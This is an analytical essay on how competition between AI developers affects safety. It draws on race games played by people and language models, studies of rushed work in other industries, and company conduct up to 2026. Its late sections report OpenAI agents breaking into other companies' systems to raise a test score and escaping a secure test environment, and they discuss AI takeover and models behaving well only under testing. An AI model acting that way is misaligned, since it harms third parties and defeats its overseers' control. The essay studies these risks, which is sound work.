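In the game, only the winner risked a setback, and it did not affect the rival. The loser was safe, however recklessly they had played, so losing could be better than winning. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and a rival plays unsafe in all nine rounds. A player who plays safe in the first round and unsafe in the rest finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only 11.8. The loser would not have this protection if the hazard were shared.

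Domingos and Han never varied the amount of competition. Every participant had one rival and the same prize, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe play the rivalry caused. Unsafe moves also paid more in each round, so someone with no rival might have chosen them too.

Finally, nobody outside the race gained from faster progress or suffered from a setback, so the experiment tests how people behave once they are in a race, but not whether the public would be better off without one.

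### Language models in the same game

Language models can play thousands of races cheaply, so researchers could use them to try out rules that would be expensive to test on people. This works only if the models play for reasons similar to people's. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race and compared them with the human participants.

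In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but apparently for different reasons. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of its predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied more than GPT-5-nano. A computer analysis sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, all of which appeared among people, while three of them covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races.

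Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Pham and colleagues told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, using one of six descriptions that ranged from cautious to bold. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An experimenter could easily produce a reckless or a careful race just by choosing the description.

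In races with three, four and five players, which are closer to the real AI industry, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. There is no steady trend, and these races don't isolate the effect of the number of players, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed too.

A more basic problem is that a model can give a sensible-looking answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested for this by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, questions about the rules and the state of play.

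| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Work out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A player that can't work out who is ahead can't be reacting to falling behind, even if its moves suggest that it is. The same model also behaved differently when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. Changing the story around the game changed how the model played when P stood for the safe move, but not when Q did, even though the game was identical.

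Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wasn't one of the seven models compared with people, and much stronger models probably follow the game better. But Pham and colleagues don't report the same test for those seven, so the models' moves are weak evidence about strategy and even weaker evidence about how the people running AI companies would behave.

### Experiments that vary the competition

Other researchers have varied competition directly, though not in games about AI. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave worse. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to one of the designs, in a version either with or without competition.

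In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, so they could cheat. They earned 10 pence for each answer they claimed, and in the competitive version they got a 70 pence bonus for claiming more than a randomly chosen opponent. In another design, participants decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity after either competing for a £10 prize or doing the same task without one.

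Competition made behavior slightly worse on average, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person from each version at random, the one who had competed would have behaved worse about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. The results varied a lot between designs, and competition seemed to improve behavior in two of them. Huber and colleagues estimate that a single new experiment of this kind could easily find a moderate effect in either direction. That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any one race game, including the one by Domingos and Han.

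Experiments with contests over risk-taking are closer to an AI race. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10 percent of participants followed that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Risk-taking fell when there were fewer contestants and when participants stopped getting feedback on what the winners had done. In most models of AI races, developers take risks because they benefit from doing so. A crowded contest might be more dangerous than those models imply, since these participants took risks even when they didn't benefit.

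*The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* compared contests between two players with contests among eight, and contests where luck matters more with contests where a small advantage decides the winner. The effect of the number of players on risk taking depended on how much luck mattered, and vice versa. This fits the theoretical result that the danger from an extra competitor depends on how much a slight lead is worth.

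Competition has benefits in the laboratory too. Schmidt, Fey and Thoma (2017), in *Competition and Incentives*, varied the number of competing sellers while keeping the financial reward for effort the same. Participants worked significantly harder to cut costs when they had competitors than when they had a monopoly. Competition can therefore produce both more useful effort and more reckless gambles, but these studies measured the two separately, so we can't calculate a net effect from them.

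### Races in which everyone shares the disaster

In the contests above, a failed gamble hurts mainly the person who took it. Economists and psychologists study shared disasters with collective-risk games, usually to learn about climate policy. Members of a group decide how much of their own money to put toward preventing a disaster, and if the total is too small, everyone may lose what they kept. These games include the shared hazard missing from the race experiment, but in the usual version nobody gets a prize for being ahead of the others.

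In the role-play exercise Intelligence Rising, four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and decide how to spend their research capacity, and they can keep some of these choices secret. If several teams build extremely advanced AI systems at the end, a separate dice roll for each one determines whether it is safe, and one unsafe system can ruin the outcome for everybody.

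Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 simulation games played between 2020 and 2024. In the games, companies often talked to governments about safety while neglecting it in their own research. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply with such an agreement, at least one team usually cheated. In many games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

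The facilitators let teams delay deployment in almost every game, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though the players knew of the danger. In at least 10 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that games often went better when players paused earlier, before anyone had reached general AI, so stopping may be easier at that stage.

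These games are useful for finding ways a race could go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it would. No group played without a race for comparison. The rules rewarded teams for reaching advanced AI, and the designers set up the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games.

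No one appears to have run the decisive experiment. Researchers would need to randomly assign groups to race for a large prize, race for a small one, or follow a common rule on speed, and vary the number of competitors. Any player's unsafe move would raise the chance of a disaster in which all the players and some outsiders lost their money. The outsiders would also need to earn more if the technology arrived sooner, because otherwise the experiment would leave out the main argument for competition.

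The researchers could then add up everyone's earnings and find the level of danger at which competition stopped helping the group. They would have to choose the size of the benefits and the disaster themselves, so they couldn't tell us whether the real AI race is above or below that level. But they could find out whether people slow down as a shared danger grows, and whether a common rule helps enough to justify the delay.

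## Evidence from other fields where competitors traded care for speed

Scientists, garages, banks and drug companies have raced their rivals with careers and fortunes at stake, and researchers have measured how some of those races affected the quality of the work. Participants in race experiments, by contrast, risk a few pounds in an invented contest.

### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than the second. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tests whether this makes the work worse, using a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. Every structure in the archive has objective quality scores, such as how much detail the data show and how well the model fits data the scientists set aside for checking.

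Hill and Stein first estimated how appealing each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They used the protein's type, the organism and gene it came from, and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

The appealing proteins had about a 10 percent chance of having two teams racing to finish them, compared with 6 percent for the less appealing ones. Teams got from raw data to a finished structure about two and a half months faster on the appealing proteins than on the less appealing ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile if the scores follow a bell curve.

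Appealing proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for a protein's size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to fill gaps in the archive. These groups publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. They spent slightly longer on appealing proteins, and the quality of their work fell much less than other scientists' did. The difference between the two kinds of team implies that competition shortened the work by over four months and lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is roughly 60 percent of the total drop. The rest could come from difficulty or from some rivalry among the public groups.

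Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group planned only about 3 percent fewer checks, though people may not like to admit they would cut corners. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers.

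The reward for being first doesn't have to be enormous to cause a rush. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations, so they kept most of the reward.

Poor structures mainly hurt other researchers, especially those who design drugs to fit a protein. By one common standard, about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories weren't detailed enough for drug design. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually had to start again with a new experiment. If a rushed structure takes six months and a careful one takes a year, a good structure arrives after 18 months instead of 12.

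Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. They don't subtract the value of having a rough structure sooner, so the estimate doesn't prove that racing did more harm than good.

### Garages that compete to be lenient

In New York, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price, but a garage can still attract customers by passing cars that should fail. One trick is to erase the fault codes in the car's computer before the test.

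*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million car tests from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within about two blocks raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. About 7,000 of every 100,000 cars normally fail, and with one more rival nearby, garages would pass about 90 of those.

Garages lost business by testing honestly, since drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year. Garages that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a city or an electric utility, didn't become more lenient when more garages were nearby. That suggests competition for customers made the other garages more lenient, rather than something else about crowded areas.

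The effect in New York may be small because its garages already had plenty of competition. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where about half of the local markets had only one inspection firm and the government decided when to let in another. When a rival entered, the share of older cars that failed the smog test fell by half, from about 10 to 5 percent. The change was largest where a monopoly gained its first competitor, and further rivals added little. Failure rates began to fall at least six months before the new station opened, apparently because the existing firm wanted a reputation for easy passes.

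Barahona and colleagues also found that air pollution rose by about 20 percent in markets with a new competitor. That is a large effect for a 5-point change in pass rates, and an earlier California study found that repairs after a failed test had no measurable effect on air quality. The evidence that competition made inspectors lenient is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much harm the leniency did.

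Drivers wanted the leniency and other people breathed the exhaust, so better information for buyers wouldn't have helped. Enforcement didn't eliminate the problem either. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to a single firm, chosen by competitive bidding. Firms would then compete for the contract rather than for individual drivers.

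AI safety tests could suffer from the same problem if developers chose and paid their own evaluators. A strict evaluator would lose business to a lenient one, and the public would bear much of the risk. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators to developers.

### Banks with less to lose

A bank that fails loses all its future profits. Suppose a risky set of loans would add 10 million dollars to a bank's profits but create a 5 percent chance of failure. A bank whose future profits are worth 300 million dollars should refuse, because the risk would cost it 15 million on average. If competition reduced those future profits to 100 million, the risk would cost only 5 million, and the bank would gain by taking it. But competition also lowers the interest that borrowers pay, which gives them less reason to take on risky projects. Either effect could be larger, so we would need data to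 tell which is.

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses a quirk in US banking regulation from the late 1800s to study competition. Founding a national bank took twice as much capital in a town with more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. When a new census put a town above that threshold, new banks faced a higher barrier to entry, but the rules for existing banks stayed the same.

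Over the next ten years, existing banks in towns just above the line increased their lending by 13 to 15 percentage points less than existing banks in towns just below it. The banks above the line were also about 5 percentage points less likely to fail. That difference is larger than the average failure rate of 4 percent, so its exact size is doubtful. Farms produced more in the towns that banks could enter more easily. Competition seems to have brought both more growth and more failures. *A comment on "Effects of Banking Competition"* (2024) reproduces these results and describes them as mostly stable, though sometimes sensitive to the sample and control variables used.

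Existing banks began to lend differently as soon as the census came out, before any difference in the number of competitors could appear. As in Chile, expecting a rival was enough to change behavior.

Other studies disagree on whether competition makes banks riskier. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2023) found that stronger competition substantially increased risk by cutting banks' profits and pushing them into riskier services. *Competition and bank stability* (Goetz, 2018) found that when American states made it easier to enter urban markets, banks had fewer bad loans and failed less often. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová) collected 598 estimates from 31 studies. The average effect was close to zero, and the results depended on how researchers defined competition and stability.

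Banking therefore gives reason not to assume that rivalry always makes firms reckless. It also resembles AI in one way that the garages don't, because one bank's failure can start a panic that brings down careful banks too. But a central bank can lend money to stop a panic, and there is no equivalent for an AI system that has escaped human control.

### Cars and airliners

Chile's inspection stations also check brakes and other safety equipment, and a new competitor raised pass rates on those checks by about 5 percentage points. Yet Barahona and colleagues found no evidence of more accidents. Unlike a dirty exhaust, bad brakes give drivers a strong reason to make repairs whether or not the car passes. Accidents have many other causes, though, so the study could have missed a small increase.

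The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, and new airlines entered with cheap tickets. Price competition didn't prevent the rate of fatal accidents from continuing its long decline. This doesn't show that competition made flying safer, because better aircraft and navigation would probably have reduced accidents anyway.

Passengers can't inspect an engine, but they hear about crashes and can avoid an airline that has them. A crash can also destroy an expensive plane and kill the airline's own crew. Regulators certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and they can ground it later.

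The Boeing 737 MAX shows how these protections can fail. Boeing developed it under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and left new flight-control software out of the pilots' manuals. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane only after the second crash, and kept it grounded until Boeing had changed it.

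### The race for a Covid-19 vaccine

Drug companies had strong reasons to hurry in 2020, because the first working vaccines would bring enormous orders and by December Covid-19 was killing more than 10,000 people a day. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January, and American regulators authorized a vaccine eleven months later. Earlier vaccines had usually taken years to develop.

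The companies saved much of this time by working on several steps at once. They prepared large trials while still running small ones, and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments shared the financial risk. If a vaccine had failed its trial, its maker would have thrown the doses away, so manufacturing them early risked money rather than patients' safety.

Companies couldn't skip the final trial if they wanted to sell a Covid-19 vaccine in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration asked for a vaccine that was at least 50 percent effective and for at least two months of safety data on half of the volunteers after their last dose. A company that finished first with a useless vaccine therefore couldn't have sold it. In the trial by Pfizer and BioNTech, which had about 44,000 volunteers, 8 people who received the vaccine later fell ill with Covid-19,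 compared with 162 who received a placebo.

The hurry still caused mistakes. AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half a dose, which made its results harder to trust. Hill and Stein cite this as an error that probably came from time pressure. The vaccine also caused a rare clotting disorder that the trials were too small to detect. Doctors noticed it after millions of people had received the vaccine, and several governments then restricted its use. Regulators can catch common dangers before a product goes on sale, but they may find rare ones only afterward, so they need to be able to withdraw it.

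The trial requirement also depended on each government being willing to enforce it. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the main trial had begun. A race between countries can thus tempt a regulator to relax the rules that make a race between companies safe.

Nobody knows how fast a single COVID-19 vaccine developer would have been with the same public money and scientific knowledge. But having several developers was valuable because some candidates failed, including two that Merck abandoned in January 2021. Governments had also ordered doses from several companies in advance, so coming second could still be very profitable. Companies therefore had less reason to cut corners, though they still had reason to move quickly.

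### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, worried that the bomb might kill everyone, a risk that a bad vaccine or airliner doesn't pose. Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of the explosion could make nuclei in the air or the oceans fuse, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. Polborn quotes the memoir of Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

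Hans Bethe soon concluded that such a reaction was practically impossible. It could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They made assumptions that exaggerated the danger and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But they wanted more work done, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

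In a later account, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, and that the calculation gave a slightly lower figure. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the scientists had chosen the right model. Bethe also objected to the figure, insisting that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probability.

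Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, was two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had calculated, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would be almost inert. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

The Americans were also racing a rival that had largely dropped out. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb program, mainly because it expected the work to take too long to affect the war. Albert Speer, its armaments minister, later wrote that Hitler was also unhappy about the possibility of an uncontrollable chain reaction, though Speer's memoir isn't a reliable source. American leaders didn't know Germany had fallen so far behind. They tested their bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and by then they intended to use it against Japan.

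The episode shows that people in a desperate race can still take seriously a danger to everyone, but not that they would give up the race to avoid it. A few physicists could check the danger while everyone else kept working. Their answer allowed the project to continue, so nobody learned whether its leaders would have stopped if the answer had been worse.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

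| Case | Who bore the harm | Could buyers see the problem? | Who could stop an unsafe product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Later researchers and drug designers | Yes, from published scores | Journals, by rejecting the paper |
| Emissions tests | People who breathed the air | Yes, but they wanted leniency | State auditors, usually afterward |
| Banks in the late 1800s | Depositors, borrowers and their towns | Partly, from published accounts | Federal examiners |
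| Airliners | Passengers and crew | Rarely before a crash | Aviation regulators, before and after sale |
| Covid-19 vaccines | People who took them | Only from trial results | Drug regulators, before and after sale |
| The first atomic bomb | Potentially everyone | It had no buyers | The project's own leaders and the government |

Visible quality wasn't enough to prevent harm. Biologists could look up the quality score of a rushed structure, but researchers still benefited from being first. Vaccines and airliners were much harder for buyers to judge, yet they were usually safe because companies had to satisfy a regulator before selling them. Under such a rule, companies race to pass the test first, so they gain nothing by skipping the work needed to pass it. The rule works only if the test measures the danger and the company doesn't control the result, as the 737 MAX shows.

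Many AI products resemble airliners in that customers can leave after a bad failure. Emissions tests are a closer comparison for a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who aren't customers. A developer's customers might even prefer a system with fewer safeguards because it refuses fewer requests.

The vaccine race is the best example of competition under a common safety standard, but general AI would be harder to regulate this way. A vaccine trial exposes a limited number of volunteers, and an experimental vaccine can't copy itself or try to pass the test. A dangerous AI system might behave well during testing. It could also cause harm inside the company that built it, before anyone applied for permission to sell it. Regulators would therefore have to limit development as well as sales, and they don't yet have a test of AI safety as reliable as a large randomized trial.

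Fears about the atomic bomb are the closest match to fears about general AI, but the physicists' question was much easier to answer. They could compare the energy that fusion would release with the energy that the gas would lose. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for whether a system much more capable than people would remain under control.

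## What AI companies have done under competition, 2022 to 2026

AI companies have raced each other in public since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. We can compare their conduct over those four years with the record of the garages, banks and drug companies.

### Cheaper and better AI

AI developers charge business customers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022. By October 2024, Google was selling a model that did as well on a common test of general knowledge for $0.07 per million, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The research group Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of several tests (*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, 2025). It found that prices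 fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50.

Those prices are for a fixed level of ability. Customers who always buy the best model have saved much less, and running an AI agent for hours uses far more tokens than asking a chatbot a question.

A monopolist's costs would also have fallen as chips and methods improved, but it would have had less reason to lower its prices. The effect of competition is clearest in a Chinese price war in May 2024, which began after DeepSeek, a small company, released a cheap and capable model. On May 21 Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent, and within hours Baidu made two of its own free. Neither company's costs can have fallen that much in a day. But both had other large businesses that could cover losses, so some of these prices may have been below cost.

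AI has also improved quickly. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5 percent in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. Nobody knows how long a single company would have taken to make this progress, but rivals have certainly made each other hurry. When DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI launched a new reasoning model four days later, but this is weak evidence of a response to DeepSeek, because Altman had already said in December that the model would arrive around then.

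About 100 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2023. OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026, and a month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Most people use these services for free. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others let anyone download their models and run them independently. This makes it hard for one supplier to cut a customer off, but it also prevents a developer from withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous.

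### When customers and investors reward care

Competition has made visible mistakes expensive. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. In December 2025, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on many tests, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the priorities included speed and reliability, which customers would welcome, and answering a wider range of questions, which could mean refusing fewer dangerous ones.

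Customers can also reward bad behavior in a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI responded by withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but it had launched the update anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

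Anthropic has long said that it wants to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI published a comparable policy that December, and Google DeepMind the following May. They may have been copying Anthropic, but they may also have been responding to the British government, which had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies for a summit in November 2023.

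A more recent case is similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. Anthropic's example may have put pressure on OpenAI, though OpenAI had also just had serious security failures and needed to reassure people.

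An AI company can still delay a release when it has competitors. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and could never take the model back once it was out. The delay lasted less than a month, and OpenAI gave up little revenue by waiting because it planned to give the model away.

### Rushed launches and shorter tests

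Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. It held Claude back, partly because it feared starting a race, according to a profile in *TIME* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had ordered a quick launch because they worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, and that employees had it ready in thirteen days.

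Google declared a code red in response to ChatGPT and released Bard in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the next month that employees who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar" and that one had begged the company not to launch it. According to Bloomberg, the head of Google's AI governance team overruled a risk evaluation by team members who thought Bard wasn't ready. She said she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. The link to competition is strong, because Google had kept similar chatbots private for years and released one within months of ChatGPT's success.

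OpenAI's safety tests seem to have become shorter. It spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to upstage a rival but doesn't prove that it shortened the tests for that reason.

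In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both could be right. A short automated test can cover more ground than a long manual one. But one person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months, and nobody could repeat that kind of search in a week.

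Other lapses happened while companies were competing, but competition may not have caused them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 that July and didn't publish a safety report until August. Neither company said it had rushed to keep up, and a late report doesn't show that a company skipped the tests.

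The most serious known failure came to light in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier. If they did so to keep up with rivals, the breach would be evidence that racing does harm, but managers also ignore warnings in companies that have no close competitors.

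The breach also shows that a company in a race can pause training. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training its models, and *Fortune* reported in September that OpenAI had paused training a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. In both cases the danger was visible and the company had caused it, which is a much stronger reason to stop than a risk that was only forecast.

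### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Companies' formal policies are better evidence of their motives, because companies have named competition there as a reason for relaxing their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment publicly, checks that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

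There is a reasonable argument for this clause. Suppose two companies sell models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and only one has safeguards. A criminal will use the model without them, so strict safeguards on the other inconvenience honest customers and prevent little harm. The argument is weaker for AI systems that might escape their developers' control, because each poorly guarded system adds another chance of disaster, whatever other companies have done.

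If every developer had such a clause, one company's careless release would also allow all the others to relax their safeguards, much as the least careful player determines the danger in Polborn's model. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage but doesn't prevent safeguards from weakening. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception in a footnote, with a promise to press the US government for regulation if the company used it.

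Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

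Anthropic's other reasons were that tests were too crude to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet the strictest security standards without a government's help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it adds regular public reports on risk. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and believed the risk of catastrophe was significant.

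This is the clearest case of competition changing a company's safety rules, because Anthropic cited its rivals as a reason for the change. Models of a race would also predict it, since a developer that expects the others to continue sees little benefit in stopping alone, while one with a comfortable lead can wait without losing it. But the only evidence we have of Anthropic's motives is its own account. Its sales were growing fast, which gave it an obvious financial reason to avoid a pause, and it could have sincerely believed its argument while also finding it convenient.

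The change also does not show that Anthropic became less careful in practice. The company had never invoked its promise to stop training, so dropping the promise removed only a possible future restraint.

### The attempts to slow down in 2026

In an earlier attempt to slow AI development, thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. No leading company paused, and Musk, who had signed, announced xAI four months later. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

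The 2026 campaign began inside the companies with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that appeared on July 28. At one count, it had 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

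The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That would be valuable in a stag hunt, because a player who expects the others to hold back has a reason to do the same.

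Altman, usually an advocate of rapid progress, said after the Hugging Face breach that companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare. By early September, Pachocki said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

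Amodei's essay followed on September 12 (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, a large group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

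Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. These are the judgments of one well-informed executive with a large financial stake, and he offers no calculation to support them. The table compares his three steps with the open letter and the accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29.

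| Proposal | Who acts | Limit on speed | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | The American government, with other countries | None yet, only the tools for one | None |
| Amodei's first step | Each company admits outside evaluators | None | None unless governments require it |
| Amodei's second step | Companies in democracies, with government support | Yes | Not specified |
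| Amodei's third step | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Possibly | Would depend on the treaty |
| White House accord, September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | None | None |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow anyone down. It would make a later agreement easier to check, and Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that hidden capabilities are one of the main obstacles to pacing. Anthropic's leader publicly wanted to slow down, but the company didn't promise to do so alone.

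Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company is to monitor its own models for dangerous abilities, have a separate internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. It leaves open turning these four controls into law later. In Gan's model, such an accord wouldn't slow the race, because every lab would still gain as much from speeding up.

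Those involved disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. On the same day, Basu notes, OpenAI announced new products meant to work more independently, including a personal assistant. Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public. In its leaked prospectus, which pointed to a value of more than 2 trillion dollars, it warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence, though it was reportedly seeking at least 30 billion dollars from private investors.

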